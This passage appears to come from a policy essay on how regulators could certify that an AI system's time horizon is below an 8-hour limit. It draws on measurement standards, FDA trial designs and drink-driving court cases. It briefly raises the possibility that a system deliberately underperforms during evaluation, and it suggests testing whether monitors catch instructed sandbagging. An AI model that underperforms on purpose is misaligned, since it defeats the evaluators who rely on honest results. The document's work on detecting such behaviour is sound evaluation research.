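OIML's procedures apply to a quantity that the rule defines precisely enough to have essentially one true value. They also assume that the tester has corrected for every known significant systematic effect and can describe the remaining uncertainty with probabilities. A time horizon meets these conditions only partly, unlike the mass of a steel weight.

A time horizon can have a stable true value if the rule specifies the model, the scaffold, the token budget, the kind of task and the treatment of cheating. If the rule does not specify all of these, there may be several true values. METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are an example, and no guard band of ordinary width could cover their range.

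A time horizon also lacks a traceable unit. A laboratory can trace its mass measurements through a series of calibrations to an agreed standard, but the hours in a time horizon depend on which people attempted the tasks and, for most long tasks, on a researcher's estimate. Regulators could keep a few fixed AI systems as reference items and have every laboratory measure them. This would reveal a laboratory whose results were unusually high or low, but not an error in human times that all the laboratories shared.

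The least satisfactory part is the uncertainty, because the interval of 3 to 12 hours leaves out systematic effects such as weak elicitation. WADA requires laboratories to treat random and systematic effects alike and combine them as variances. If the systematic effects in the invented case had a standard error of 0.5 doublings, the total would be

√(0.51² + 0.5²) = 0.71 doublings

Guarded acceptance would then pass only readings up to 3.5 hours, and guarded rejection would fail only readings of about 18 hours or more. If the tester ignored the systematic part and kept the line at 4.5 hours, a system exactly at the limit would pass 12% of the time instead of 5%. A tester who has already added an allowance for weak elicitation should leave that effect out of the combined figure, so that it isn't counted against the developer twice.

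The assumed distribution of measurement errors can also change the verdict. LabRulez's *Use of uncertainty in compliance*, a summary of guidance for chemists, gives an example with a limit of 2 nanograms per gram and a reading of 3.3. If the errors are lognormal, meaning normal on a logarithmic scale, the failing line is 3.6 and the sample passes. If they are normal, the line is about 3.2 and the sample could fail.

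The invented horizon has lognormal errors, because its interval is symmetric in doublings. A tester who wrongly treated the errors as normal in hours, with the same 35% relative error at the limit, would set the lines at 3.3 and 12.7 hours instead of 4.5 and 14.3. A system measured at 4 hours would then no longer be cleared as below the limit, and one measured at 13 hours would count as proven above it.

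### How a wrong uncertainty figure would show

In manufacturing, an inspector can check a decision rule by remeasuring some accepted items with a much more accurate instrument. Nobody has a much more accurate way to measure a time horizon, so certifiers have to check their rule by comparing measurements that are about equally accurate.

Suppose two laboratories measure the same system with separate sets of tasks, and each reports a standard error of 0.51 doublings. If the true standard error is 0.51, their results should differ by more than a factor of 2.7 in about 5% of comparisons. If it is 0.71, they should differ by more than that in about 16%.

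The average squared difference is a more sensitive sign, because it would be nearly twice what the stated error predicts. With 20 comparisons, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would still detect the problem only about 70% of the time. The comparisons would also miss any error that the laboratories share, such as an error in human times taken from the same source. To find an error in those times, someone would have to time new people on the same tasks.

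Until such comparisons exist, a regulator should set a minimum standard error for the guard band rather than rely on each laboratory's own figure. Under guarded acceptance, a laboratory that understates its error can clear more systems. If it reported a standard error of 0.25 doublings instead of 0.51, its passing line would rise from 4.5 hours to just over 6, and the invented system would pass on the same data. A system exactly at the 8-hour limit would then have a 21% chance of being cleared, although the laboratory would report 95% confidence.

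## Designing a test that can show a system is below the limit

A laboratory can estimate uncertainty correctly and still reach the wrong verdict by testing the wrong hypothesis. Scientists usually test for a difference by assuming there is none and checking whether the data contradict that assumption. A tester who did this would assume that the system's time horizon is at most 8 hours and look for a statistically significant excess. The invented data show no such excess, because the lower bound is only 3.4 hours, but this does not establish that the system is below the limit.

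*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) points out that a non-significant result can mean either that there is no difference or that the test was too weak to find one. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) states that a small enough evaluation can't detect anything. A developer could therefore get a result that shows no breach of the limit by paying for a weak test. The table gives the chance that a system with a true horizon of 16 hours, twice the limit, would pass under each approach. Each row has a quarter as many independent tasks as the row above it.

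| Standard error, in doublings | Passes if there is no significant excess | Passes if the upper bound is below 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 38% | 0.02% |
| 1.02 | 75% | 0.4% |
| 2.04 | 88% | 1.6% |

### The reversed hypothesis

The last column comes from reversing the hypothesis. The tester assumes that the true horizon is at or above 8 hours, and abandons that assumption only if the data contradict it strongly enough. If ĥ is the point estimate, the test statistic is

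z = (log₂ 8 − log₂ ĥ) / standard error

At 95% confidence, the system passes if z exceeds 1.645. For the invented system, z = (3 − 2.585) / 0.51 = 0.81, so it does not pass.

Rearranging the condition z > 1.645 gives

ĥ × 2^(1.645 × standard error) < 8

The left-hand side is the one-sided upper bound, so the reversed test is the same as guarded acceptance at 95% confidence, with a passing line of 4.5 hours.

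Drug regulators often use the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval instead, which gives a system at the limit a 2.5% chance of passing. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses the same convention to compare AI methods. Using it in the invented case would raise the upper bound from 10.7 hours to 12 and lower the passing line from 4.5 hours to 4. A rule that requires "95% confidence" should specify which bound to use.

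### Why a limit needs only one side

Makers of generic drugs must show that their product delivers about as much of the active ingredient into the blood as the original. Schuirmann (1987) compared two ways to do this in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*. The power approach tests for a difference and, if it finds none, estimates how likely the test was to detect a difference that mattered.

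Requiring the test to have a minimum chance of detecting a system above the limit is better than ignoring the test's weakness, but it can still clear the wrong systems. Suppose a rule cleared any system whose measured horizon was not significantly above the 8-hour limit, as long as the test had at least an 80% chance of detecting a horizon of 20 hours. The invented test has an 83% chance, so it would qualify. A system measured at 14 hours would then pass, because only measurements above 14.3 hours are significantly above the limit.

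Regulators commonly require the average amount absorbed from a generic drug to be between 80% and 125% of the amount absorbed from the original. The two one-sided tests procedure starts from the opposite assumption on each side: one test assumes that the true ratio is 80% or less, and the other assumes that it is 125% or more. The generic passes only if the data reject both assumptions at the 5% level, which happens when the 90% confidence interval for the ratio lies entirely inside the range. The chance of wrongly passing a generic stays at 5%, not 10%, because the true ratio cannot be both too low and too high.

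A time-horizon limit needs only the upper test, since a system far below 8 hours does not break the rule. Both the upper and lower tests are needed when a laboratory changes its software or task set and wants to show that the new version gives the same horizons as the old one. METR's comparison of scaffolds found no significant difference, but to establish equivalence, METR would have needed to set a range of acceptable differences in advance and get a confidence interval that fitted inside it.

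The range from 80% to 125% of a given value extends only 0.32 doublings in each direction, while the hypothetical test's 90% interval extends 0.84. The test therefore could not show that a horizon was within that range, even if its estimate matched the value exactly.

### The chance that a safe system passes

Statistical power is the chance that a test reaches a conclusion when that conclusion is true. Here it is the chance that a system below the limit passes. For a true horizon h, it is

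power = Φ(log₂(8 / h) / standard error − 1.645)

where Φ is again the share of a normal curve below a given point. With the invented test's standard error of 0.51 doublings, the chances are:

| True horizon | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | 99% |
| 3 hours | 87% |
| 4 hours | 62% |
| 6 hours | 20% |
| 8 hours | 5% |

Because even a 6-hour system usually fails, the invented system's failure to pass is weak evidence that it is above the limit.

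Designers of drug trials commonly aim for 80% or 90% power. The invented test has 80% power only for systems with true horizons of about 3.3 hours or less. To have an 80% chance of showing that a 6-hour system is below the limit, the tester would have to cut the standard error to 0.17 doublings, a third of its present size, which would take many more tasks. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) advises testers to plan the sample size or power before they evaluate the systems. To do so, they would have to guess the horizon, perhaps from an earlier version or other benchmarks.

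### Where a margin comes from

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts a reversed test called a non-inferiority trial, usually when giving patients a placebo would be unethical. The trial compares a new drug with an established one and, under FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), starts from the assumption that the new drug is worse by at least a margin fixed in advance. It succeeds only if the upper bound on how much worse the new drug could be is below that margin.

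FDA's evaluation of reteplase, a treatment for heart attacks, shows how to derive a margin. Earlier trials had found that an established drug, streptokinase, cut the death rate by 2.6 percentage points compared with a placebo, with a lower bound of 2.1. If the death rate with reteplase were 2.1 points higher than with streptokinase, reteplase might have no benefit. Based on clinical judgment, a new drug also had to keep at least half of that 2.1-point benefit, so the trial had to rule out an increase in the death rate of 1.05 points. It did, and FDA approved reteplase.

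The FDA is strict about the larger margin, because a drug that fails to meet it may not work at all. It can be flexible about the smaller one, and might accept a trial that ruled out losing more than 52% of the benefit when the margin was 50%.

A horizon rule could make the same distinction. If the legislature chose 8 hours because experts thought serious danger began at 16, every certificate should have to rule out 16 hours, but a result that narrowly fails to rule out 8 could lead to further testing. The invented upper bound of 10.7 hours is low enough to rule out 16.

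### The FDA's two bounds for diabetes drugs

The 2016 guidance does not cover drug safety trials, whose purpose is closer to that of a horizon limit. FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) addresses one safety problem. Cardiovascular disease is the leading cause of death among people with diabetes, and FDA wanted more assurance that new drugs for type 2 diabetes did not add to the risk.

The guidance used a risk ratio, which compares how often patients on the new drug and patients in a control group had events such as heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. What a company had to do depended on the upper end of the two-sided 95% interval:

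- To apply for approval, the company should show that it was below 1.8.
- If it was between 1.3 and 1.8 and the drug's benefits justified approval, the company generally had to run a further trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3.
- If it was already below 1.3, the company generally did not need that trial.

The first bound is much easier to meet. If a drug has no effect on cardiovascular risk, ruling out a ratio of 1.3 takes about five times as many events as ruling out 1.8, since (ln 1.8 / ln 1.3)² is about 5. Companies could therefore start selling a drug before they had enough evidence to rule out 1.3. FDA also considered the estimated ratio, and noted that an estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper bound was below 1.8.

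FDA withdrew the guidance in March 2020 and published a replacement, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020). None of the cardiovascular trials completed by then had found an increased risk of ischemic events, which are caused by blocked blood supply. Some had found a reduced risk, and RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports that FDA approved Jardiance and Victoza for reducing cardiovascular deaths. FDA's advisers had argued in 2018 that trials after approval should depend on warning signs in a drug's own data instead of being the same for every drug.

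The 2020 draft replaces the two bounds with minimum patient exposure: at least 4,000 patient-years in late-stage trials, with at least 1,500 patients taking the drug for a year and 500 for two years. FDA still listed it as a draft in May 2026.

The clean record may mean that these drugs were never dangerous to the heart, or that companies abandoned risky ones before the large trials. Either way, FDA had some basis for relaxing the rule. An AI regulator would have less reason to relax a limit after a run of clearances. If the horizons of leading systems double every few months, finding twenty systems below 8 hours is poor evidence that the next one will also be below 8 hours.

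### A staged certificate

The 2008 bounds are still a useful model for systems that are hard to classify. A certificate for the 8-hour limit could have two stages:

| One-sided 95% upper bound | Certificate | The developer's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Below 8 hours | Full | Renew it when it expires |
| 8 to 12 hours, with a point estimate below 8 | Provisional, for six months | Keep the weights private, report incidents and complete a second evaluation |
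| Any other result | None | Follow the rules for systems above the limit |

The invented system would get a provisional certificate. The 12-hour threshold is only an example, and a legislature would need to derive the actual threshold from the danger the limit is meant to prevent.

The condition on the point estimate deals with the problem the FDA saw in a risk ratio of 1.5. Suppose a precise test gives an estimate of 10 hours, with a standard error of 0.12 doublings. The upper bound is 11.5 hours, which is below 12, but the lower bound is 8.7 hours. Without the condition, the system could get a provisional certificate even though the data show it is above the limit.

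With the invented test's standard error, a system needs a measured horizon of about 6.7 hours or less to get at least a provisional certificate. A system with a true horizon of 6 hours has a 62% chance of getting at least a provisional certificate, compared with 20% for a full one. But a system exactly at 8 hours still has a 31% chance, and the chance doesn't fall to 5% until the true horizon reaches 12 hours. The provisional stage therefore needs its own duties and should not be available to a developer that plans to publish the weights.

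Unlike ILAC's conditional pass, the provisional certificate has an outer bound. If the estimate were still 6 hours but the standard error were twice as large, the upper bound would be about 19 hours. The system could get a conditional pass, because its estimate is below the limit, but not a provisional certificate.

The FDA let companies combine results from before and after approval, and a horizon rule could do the same. If the second evaluation is as large as the first, the combined estimate has to be below about 5.3 hours. The invented system would then need a result of 4.7 hours or less in the second evaluation. If its true horizon is 6 hours, it has about a one-in-four chance of getting that result, so its developer has a reason to pay for a larger second evaluation. The plan has to fix the size of both evaluations and the rule for combining them before the first run.

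### A reference system in the same test

The reversed hypothesis protects against random error, but not against a test that cannot measure long horizons properly. If a broken tool prevents a system with a 16-hour horizon from finishing long tasks, the system might score 3 hours no matter how many tasks the test contains.

Drug researchers use "assay sensitivity" to mean a trial's ability to detect a difference of a specified size if there is one. If two drugs perform equally well in a trial, either both worked or neither did. FDA notes that even well-run trials of treatments for depression and pain often fail to distinguish an effective drug from a placebo, so researchers may learn nothing about a new drug from a finding of "no difference" in such a trial. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) adds that many of its points about efficacy trials also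 apply to tests of specific safety hypotheses.

Studies of heart rhythm check assay sensitivity directly. Some drugs lengthen the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat visible on an electrocardiogram, which can lead to a dangerous rhythm. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline E14/S7B* (2022) provides international guidance on these studies. Researchers include a positive control, a drug already known to lengthen the interval. If the study detects the control's effect, then finding no such effect from the new drug is evidence that the new drug doesn't lengthen the interval.

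The positive control must not be too strong, because a study that detects a large effect might still miss a lengthening of around 5 milliseconds, which is the size that concerns regulators. The EMA also expects the control to have roughly its usual effect. If its effect is unusually small, the study may be underestimating the new drug's effect too.

A tester can check a horizon test by running it on a reference system known to exceed the limit. The tester would use the same tasks, token budget and scoring, and the same scaffold where possible. If the test put the reference system below the 8-hour limit, the tester could not use that test to show that any other system is below it.

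That check alone would miss moderate faults. A fault that halved every horizon would bring a 24-hour reference down to 12, still above the limit, but would also make a 10-hour system look like a 5-hour one. The reference should be closer to the limit, perhaps at 12 hours, and the tester should compare the reference's result with its usual horizon on the same tasks. If repeat measurements of the reference normally agree to within 10%, a drop from 12 hours to 8.5 would be a clear warning of a fault.

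Finding a suitable reference system would not be easy. Even Claude Opus 4.6 would not qualify, because METR's data did not prove that its time horizon was above 8 hours. The regulator would have to measure a candidate on far more tasks than an ordinary certificate requires, and keep access to it after its developer stopped offering it.

A reference system also can't reveal every fault. The scaffold may suit the reference better than the new system, and the new system may deliberately underperform while the reference does not. To test whether the monitors can detect deliberate underperformance, the tester could instruct a strong system to underperform in some runs. If the monitors rarely detect it, their failure to flag the new system is poor evidence that it wasn't underperforming.

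Heart-rhythm studies also keep the people who read the electrocardiograms from knowing which drug each participant took. Horizon testers could similarly hide the system's name from the reviewers who look for cheating and correct scoring errors. Otherwise, a reviewer who expects the reference to score high might look harder for scoring errors in its failed runs.

### Measuring the gap to the reference

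The tester can also use the reference to estimate the new system's horizon. Running both systems on the same tasks gives an estimate of the ratio between their horizons. Much of the error from the choice of tasks cancels out because an unusually hard task tends to lower both results. Bioequivalence studies gain precision similarly by giving both drugs to each participant. *Exact calculation of power and sample size in bioequivalence studies* (Shen, Russek-Cohen and Slud, 2014) reports that these studies most often have fewer than 60 participants.

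*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* recommends this kind of pairing for AI systems. It also recommends keeping tasks from the same project together when estimating the error, as METR's bootstrap does with task families, but warns that this works poorly with very few projects.

The reference's own horizon is uncertain, so the tester has to combine two errors. Suppose that the reference's horizon has a standard error of 0.2 doublings, the ratio has one of 0.3, and together they put the new system at 5 hours. FDA describes two methods that would give different verdicts here:

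- The fixed-margin method is equivalent to adding the standard errors, which gives 0.5 doublings. The upper bound is 8.8 hours, so the system fails.
- The synthesis method takes the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 0.36 doublings. The upper bound is 7.5 hours, so the system passes.

The FDA generally favors the fixed-margin method for deciding whether a drug works at all. The method's larger error leaves some room for the established drug to be less effective in the new trial than in the old ones. The same caution makes sense for a reference system, whose horizon could change if its tools changed, or if it had web access and someone had published solutions to the tasks.

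### Faults that favor clearance

In an ordinary drug trial, careless work tends to hide a real benefit, so the company has a reason to be careful. The FDA warns that carelessness tends to help the company in a non-inferiority trial, because missed doses, dropouts and poor measurements make the two drugs being compared look alike, which counts as success.

Carelessness that adds only random error to a horizon test widens the interval and makes clearance harder. Faults that turn successes into failures are dangerous because they can make a system look less capable than it is. They are a particular concern on long tasks, where software has more time to crash and a system is more likely to run out of tokens. Warning signs include a reference system scoring below its usual horizon, many runs ending in software errors, and failures on very short tasks. On the success curve used earlier, a system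 with a 6-hour horizon should pass about 98% of five-minute tasks, so a 10% failure rate would suggest a problem with the tools.

Scoring lost runs as failures can also favor clearance, because it lowers the measured horizon without any evidence that the system could not do the task. One remedy FDA suggests for missing data is to fill the gaps as if the starting assumption were true. In a horizon test, that assumption is that the system is at or above the limit. If the limit is 8 hours, a lost run on an 8-hour task would therefore count as at least half a success, because a system exactly at the limit succeeds on such tasks half the time.

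Another fault is choosing the margin after seeing the results. If a drug trial fails to show that the new drug is better, the FDA does not accept a claim of non-inferiority based on a margin chosen afterward. A developer could similarly see an upper bound of 10.7 hours and then advertise its system as "certified below 12 hours". An auditor could detect this by comparing the certificate with the dated test plan, and should be suspicious of a threshold that is missing from the plan and lies just above the upper bound.

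*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, reports the tightest margin its data support instead of choosing one. For a horizon test, that figure is the upper bound. If every certificate had to print it, readers could see that the strongest claim the invented data support is "below 10.7 hours". The legal verdict would still depend on the 8-hour limit.

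Drift can occur even when every comparison follows its plan. If each new drug only has to be almost as good as the last one, small losses can add up to a large one. The same could happen if a regulator cleared each version of an AI system whose time horizon was at most 25% longer than its predecessor's. If the first version had a horizon of 4 hours, the next four could reach 5, 6.3, 7.8 and 9.8 hours, so the fourth update would exceed the 8-hour limit even though every version had passed its comparison. Running the first and latest versions on the same tasks would reveal the drift, because their horizons would differ by a factor of 2.4. The regulator can prevent it by comparing every version with the limit or with a fixed reference system.

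## How courts treat readings close to a legal limit

For decades, courts have decided cases in which a driver's alcohol reading is barely over the limit and the instrument has a known error. Some judges and legislatures deduct the error from the reading before comparing it with the limit. Others let the judge or jury weigh the error with the rest of the evidence. A few legislatures have defined the offence as a reading over the limit, so the error no longer matters.

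In the American cases below, a reading of 0.10 means 0.10% alcohol by weight in the blood, or 0.10 grams in 210 litres of breath.

### Deducting the error in Nebraska and Alaska

Nebraska's blood-alcohol limit in 1978 was 0.10, and Dennis Bjornsen's blood test gave exactly 0.10. Under cross-examination, the state's chemist agreed that the test was accurate only to within 0.005, so the true value could have been below the limit. Apart from the test, the prosecution had little more than the smell of alcohol and a partly filled wine bottle at the scene of an accident.

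In *State v. Bjornsen*, the Nebraska Supreme Court reversed the conviction. White (1978), writing for the majority, reasoned that the legislature may choose acceptable tests, but courts decide whether the evidence is enough to convict. A test meant to show 0.10 should therefore show it "outside of any error or tolerance inherent in the testing process". White took the rule from a Missouri speeding case, where the court would not rely on a radar reading if the result fell within the radar's tolerance of 1 mile per hour. The dissenting judge replied that the statute forbade 0.10 "as shown by chemical analysis", and that legislators must have known such analyses vary slightly.

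Later Nebraska cases made the deduction depend on who had presented the evidence of error. Irwin (2002), in *State v. Munoz*, traces the main ones:

| Case | Reading | Evidence of error | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burling, 1987 | 0.164 | The driver's expert, whom the state did not contradict | The court lowered the reading to 0.086 but upheld the conviction on other evidence |
| Hvistendahl, 1987 | 0.133 | Experts on both sides | The trial court could choose between them |
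| Adams, 1997 | 0.097 | The state's own expert, who gave a range of 0.084 to 0.109 | The state failed to prove its case |
| Baue, 2000 | 0.11 | The driver's expert, who claimed an error of 0.03 either way | The trial court could disbelieve the expert |

The prosecution fails under the rule that emerged if its own evidence establishes only a range that extends below the limit. If the error figure comes from the driver's expert, the court can reject it. Two drivers with the same reading and the same claimed error can therefore get different verdicts.

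Munoz had a reading of 0.103. The trial judge deducted 10% and acquitted him, because state regulations accepted a machine whose calibration check came within 0.010 of a known value. Irwin held that this was a mistake, since nobody had shown that the tolerance for a calibration check matched the error in a driver's result. A horizon tester could make the same mistake by assuming that a new system's result is accurate to within 10% because the rules require a reference system to score within 10% of its usual horizon.

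Alaska applied a deduction outside the criminal courts. Danny Haynes had a breath reading of 0.106 against a limit of 0.10. The Intoximeter 3000 used to test him had a recognised error of 0.01, so his true level could have been between 0.096 and 0.116. A hearing officer noted the error but relied on police testimony about how Haynes looked and behaved, and found it more likely than not that he was over the limit. The state revoked his licence.

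The Alaska Supreme Court reversed that decision by three votes to two. The majority opinion in *Haynes v. Dept. of Public Safety* (Burke, 1993) compared how other states' courts interpreted their drink-driving laws. Courts in Delaware, Iowa, Minnesota, New Jersey and Texas took the offence to be a test result over the limit, and presumed that legislators had accepted the instrument's error. In Hawaii, Nebraska, Ohio and Washington, the offence was an actual alcohol level over the limit, so courts had to consider the error. Burke read Alaska's law as concerning the actual level, because nothing indicated that its legislators had considered the Intoximeter's error. A driving licence is an important property interest, so due process required the state to apply the error in Haynes's favour. The police testimony could not affect the outcome, because the statute based revocation on the test alone.

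The dissent pointed out that this combination was odd, because if the actual level matters, the state should be able to use other evidence of it. The dissent also noted that a licence hearing required only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. A reading of 0.106 with an error equally likely in either direction meets that standard, so Haynes got more protection than the standard of proof required.

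### Making the reading the offence

Under Burke, the legislature could base revocation on a test result if it expressly considered the test's error and judged it negligible. In 1996, the legislature provided that if an approved and properly calibrated instrument carries out the breath test, "the result described by statute is not affected by the instrument's working tolerance".

Albert Bushnell was convicted of drunk driving after a reading of 0.109. He challenged this law, arguing that it let officials convict people with any instrument they approved, however inaccurate. In *Bushnell v. State*, Coats (2000) upheld the law for the Alaska Court of Appeals. Coats reasoned that legislators had implicitly accepted an error of 0.01, because the state had used the Intoximeter 3000 for years and its error was well known. He conceded that using a less accurate instrument might violate due process,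 but thought it unlikely that the state would adopt one.

The dissenting judge, Mannheimer, objected that the law let an official in the state crime laboratory set the alcohol limit. That official chose the instruments and their acceptable error, with no criteria from the legislature. An error of 0.01 let the state convict some drivers whose true level was 0.09, and an error of 0.02 would extend this to drivers at 0.08. Mannheimer did not object to a limit of 0.09 or even 0.05, as long as the legislature chose it.

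Alaska's law changed again after Bushnell's case. According to Clark (2013), in *The Right to Challenge the Accuracy of Breath Test Results*, the Court of Appeals treated the reading in 2002 as creating only a presumption about the driver's alcohol level, but a 2004 statute superseded this decision. Drivers still could not use the instrument's working tolerance in their defence. Delaware similarly treats the result as the actual concentration, regardless of any error.

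Clark argues that these rules make guilt a matter of luck, because a driver who blows twice can easily get one result above the limit and one below it. One driver in Nevada had consecutive readings of 0.073 and 0.083, when the usual limit was 0.08. Clark thinks due process requires courts to hear evidence about measurement error, and proposes multiple breath tests as a cheap remedy.

### Excluding a reading that has no interval

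The courts in Nebraska and Alaska already had a figure for the error. Judges in Washington State considered whether the prosecution could use a reading without such a figure. The broadest ruling was King County District Court's *Order Suppressing Defendant's Breath-Alcohol Measurements*, which three judges issued in *State v. Fausto* in September 2010. It required the prosecution to supply a confidence interval with any reading it wanted to use. The ruling applied to every breath test in the county, so the judges did not state either defendant's reading.

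The state laboratory already had a method for calculating these intervals, but used it only on request. It made roughly 650 calculations in about ten months, during which police carried out 25,000 to 30,000 tests. The laboratory also accepted machines that consistently read up to 5% too high or too low, and did not correct individual results for this bias unless someone asked.

Two examples in the court's order show why the judges cared about intervals. Both drivers' readings averaged 0.085, so a jury that heard only that number would treat them alike. But the 99% interval ran from 0.0731 to 0.0877 for the first driver and from 0.0733 to 0.0961 for the second. With normally distributed errors and a flat prior, the chance that the true level was below the 0.08 limit is about 44% for the first driver and 14% for the second.

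The judges called a reading without an interval inherently misleading, and based their order on due process, the prosecution's duty to disclose evidence and the rules on expert testimony. But they did not require the whole interval to be above 0.08. Once the prosecution supplied the interval, a jury could hear the reading and decide how much weight to give it.

A higher trial court reversed the order, and the Washington Court of Appeals upheld the reversal in July 2013. In *State of Washington v. King County District Court West Division* (Appelwick, 2013), the appeals court held that a judge may exclude an unreliable result in a particular case but may not exclude every result that lacks an interval. Toxicologists generally accepted readings without intervals, and the witnesses knew of no other breath-testing programme in the country that offered them. Uncertainty affected how much weight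 a reading deserved, and it was up to the defendant to present evidence about it.

The appeal court rejected the district judges' legal argument, but by then the laboratory was calculating intervals for every machine it maintained and publishing the results. This made the court's rule much easier on defendants, who could raise the issue without finding the data themselves.

Washington also requires two breath samples from each driver, which must agree to within 10% of their average. According to a 2024 opinion of the state's Supreme Court, the machine doesn't have to do this calculation itself, but the prosecution must still show that the samples agree. Two independent evaluations with the invented test's standard error would agree to within 10% only about 31% of the time, even if both were sound.

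A trial judge in Michigan went as far as the King County judges, in a case where the reading was far above the limit. Jeffrey Jabrocki's blood test gave 0.29, nearly four times the legal limit according to *Admission of Blood Results Uncertain in Michigan*, an account published by the State Appellate Defender Office (SADO). The police laboratory reported no error figure, and on 6 May 2011 the judge refused to admit the result. Forensic Resources, a legal reference site, quotes the holding that calculating and reporting the error "is an essential element of the scientific methodology" for such tests.

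Jabrocki would have been under the limit only if the laboratory's reading was more than three times too high, so excluding the reading makes little sense as a way to decide whether he was over it. The exclusion makes more sense as pressure on a laboratory that had neglected its duty. Its director testified that calculating the error would be "time consuming and difficult", although auditors had told the laboratory in 2007 that it needed to. The police had produced error figures for both blood and breath tests by May 2014, according to SADO's *Can Michigan Ever Derive a Valid Uncertainty Budget for Breath Testing?* (2014). The ruling may have contributed to this, but the laboratory also needed the figures to keep its accreditation.

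Once laboratories report an error, lawyers and scientists can dispute whether it is large enough. In the 2014 article, a defence lawyer argues that an error figure for one machine and police department may be wrong for another. In LCGC, a publication for analytical chemists, critics call a laboratory's stated uncertainty of 4.3% for blood tests a gross underassessment. The laboratory had derived it only from repeated measurements of pure alcohol solutions and the manufacturer's stated uncertainty for its reference samples. A bootstrap interval for a time horizon likewise leaves out the effect of a poor scaffold.

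### Speed cameras: a legal deduction and a police policy

For most approved speed cameras, German authorities routinely deduct 3 km/h from readings up to 100 km/h and 3% from higher ones. A driver measured at 53 km/h in a 50 km/h zone therefore counts as having driven at 50 and has committed no offence.

In 1993, Germany's Federal Court of Justice made such cases quick to decide with its doctrine of the standardised measurement procedure. If a trained operator uses an approved, calibrated device according to its instructions, the trial court only has to state the method and the tolerance it deducted. It need not examine the device's accuracy unless there are concrete signs of a fault. Drivers need data to find such signs, and in 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court held that they can in principle access relevant measurement data outside the case file.

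British practice has a similar effect on drivers but a different legal basis. National police guidance generally recommends action only from 10% plus 2 miles per hour above the limit, which is 35 in a 30 zone and 79 in a 70 zone. A driver at 32 in a 30 zone is still breaking the law, and the police may act. The guidance is a policy on how to use police time and discretion, so a driver cannot rely on it as a defence.

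An AI regulator could copy either practice. If the law required it to deduct the error at 95% confidence, a developer with a reading below 14.3 hours could insist on that deduction in court. If the regulator only announced that it would not pursue systems measured below 14.3 hours, it could withdraw the policy the next month. While the policy lasted, a developer whose system measured 10 hours might still be breaking the law, which could matter to its customers and insurers.

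### The three solutions at an 8-hour limit

The invented system's reading of 6 hours is under the limit, so it resembles a driver who blows 0.06 where the limit is 0.08. If the regulator has to prove that the system is above 8 hours, this reading alone cannot do so under any of the three solutions. They give different results if the measured horizon is 10 hours, or if the developer has to prove that a system measured at 6 hours is below the limit:

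| Solution | Measured at 10 hours; the regulator must prove it is above 8 | Measured at 6 hours; the developer must prove it is below 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the error against the party with the burden, at 95% confidence | Not proven: the lower bound is 5.6 hours | Not proven: the upper bound is 10.7 hours |
| Let the fact-finder weigh the error | 74% likely to be above, before other evidence | 79% likely to be below, before other evidence |
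| Go by the reading | Above | Below |

The percentages assume a flat prior. Both would meet the ordinary civil standard of proof, but 74% would not be enough to convict in a criminal case.

Of these solutions, only weighing makes full use of other evidence. Suppose results on unrelated benchmarks suggest a horizon of 9 hours for the invented system, with a standard error of 0.5 doublings and errors independent of the main test. Combining these results with the main test gives an estimate of about 7.4 hours and raises the chance that the system is above the limit from 21% to 37%. However, two officials could weight the same benchmarks differently, and a developer could not predict the verdict from its own test.

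Relying on the reading alone is the most predictable solution. A legislature could adopt it by defining the regulated class as systems that score 8 hours or more on a named test. Courts would then not have to account for measurement error, but a system with a true time horizon well above 8 hours could score below 8 by chance and escape regulation.

Mannheimer's objection is also much stronger for time horizons than for breath tests. If a law had defined the class by METR's readings, a 20% correction like the one in March 2026 would have raised the effective limit from 8 hours to 10 without a vote. Such a law should therefore name the version of the test, cap its standard error, and require the regulator to recalculate the limit openly whenever the test changes.

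### How far the comparison with drivers holds

Alcohol tests are much more precise than horizon tests. The wider of the two 99% intervals for a reading of 0.085 spans 0.39 doublings, while a 99% interval for the invented system would span 2.6 doublings, from 2.4 to 14.9 hours. In Haynes's case, deducting the error raised the effective limit by 10%. For the invented test, a deduction at 95% confidence would raise it by 79%. Courts could be generous to drivers because only a narrow band of readings benefited. The same generosity to AI developers would exempt many of the systems the limit was meant to cover.

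Courts also trust alcohol instruments and speed cameras because officials have approved them and operators can check them against known values. In Alaska, the breath machine measures a sample of known alcohol content before and after each driver's test. The closest equivalent for a horizon test is a reference system, whose horizon is uncertain. A court that applied the German doctrine to horizon tests would presume an accuracy that nobody has established. For now, courts should expect to examine the test plan and the records of the runs.

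The reason for favouring the driver is also weaker when a company asks for permission. A criminal court deducts the error because the state has to prove guilt before it punishes someone. A developer applying for a certificate faces no punishment, and if the law makes it prove that its system is below the limit, the criminal cases don't entitle it to have the error counted in its favour.

Haynes's case is closer, because it concerned a licence and the lower standard of proof. But the state was taking away a licence Haynes already held, so the equivalent is a regulator that wants to withdraw a certificate from a developer whose product is already on sale. A legislature could reasonably require stronger evidence for withdrawing a certificate than for refusing one, as long as certificates have an expiry date. Without one, a developer that got its certificate early could keep it on evidence that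 would no longer justify granting it.

Washington's rule that defendants must raise the uncertainty themselves should not apply to applicants. The rule works there because a public laboratory calculates the intervals and anyone can look them up. An AI developer usually holds the evidence itself, so it should have to report the interval. A regulator could reject an application that lacks one even if the measured horizon is 1 hour, as the Michigan judge did with a reading of 0.29. Rejection would be a minor setback for the developer, which could calculate the interval from its existing data and apply again.

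Traffic law also suggests a way to avoid proving the horizon in every enforcement case. To convict someone of driving without a licence, the prosecution does not have to show that the person drives badly. An AI law could make it an offence to release a system without either a certificate or the required safeguards. If the developer of the invented system could not prove that it is below 8 hours but released it anyway, the regulator would have to prove only that the developer released the system without the safeguards.

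## How many tasks and runs a clear verdict takes, and what they cost

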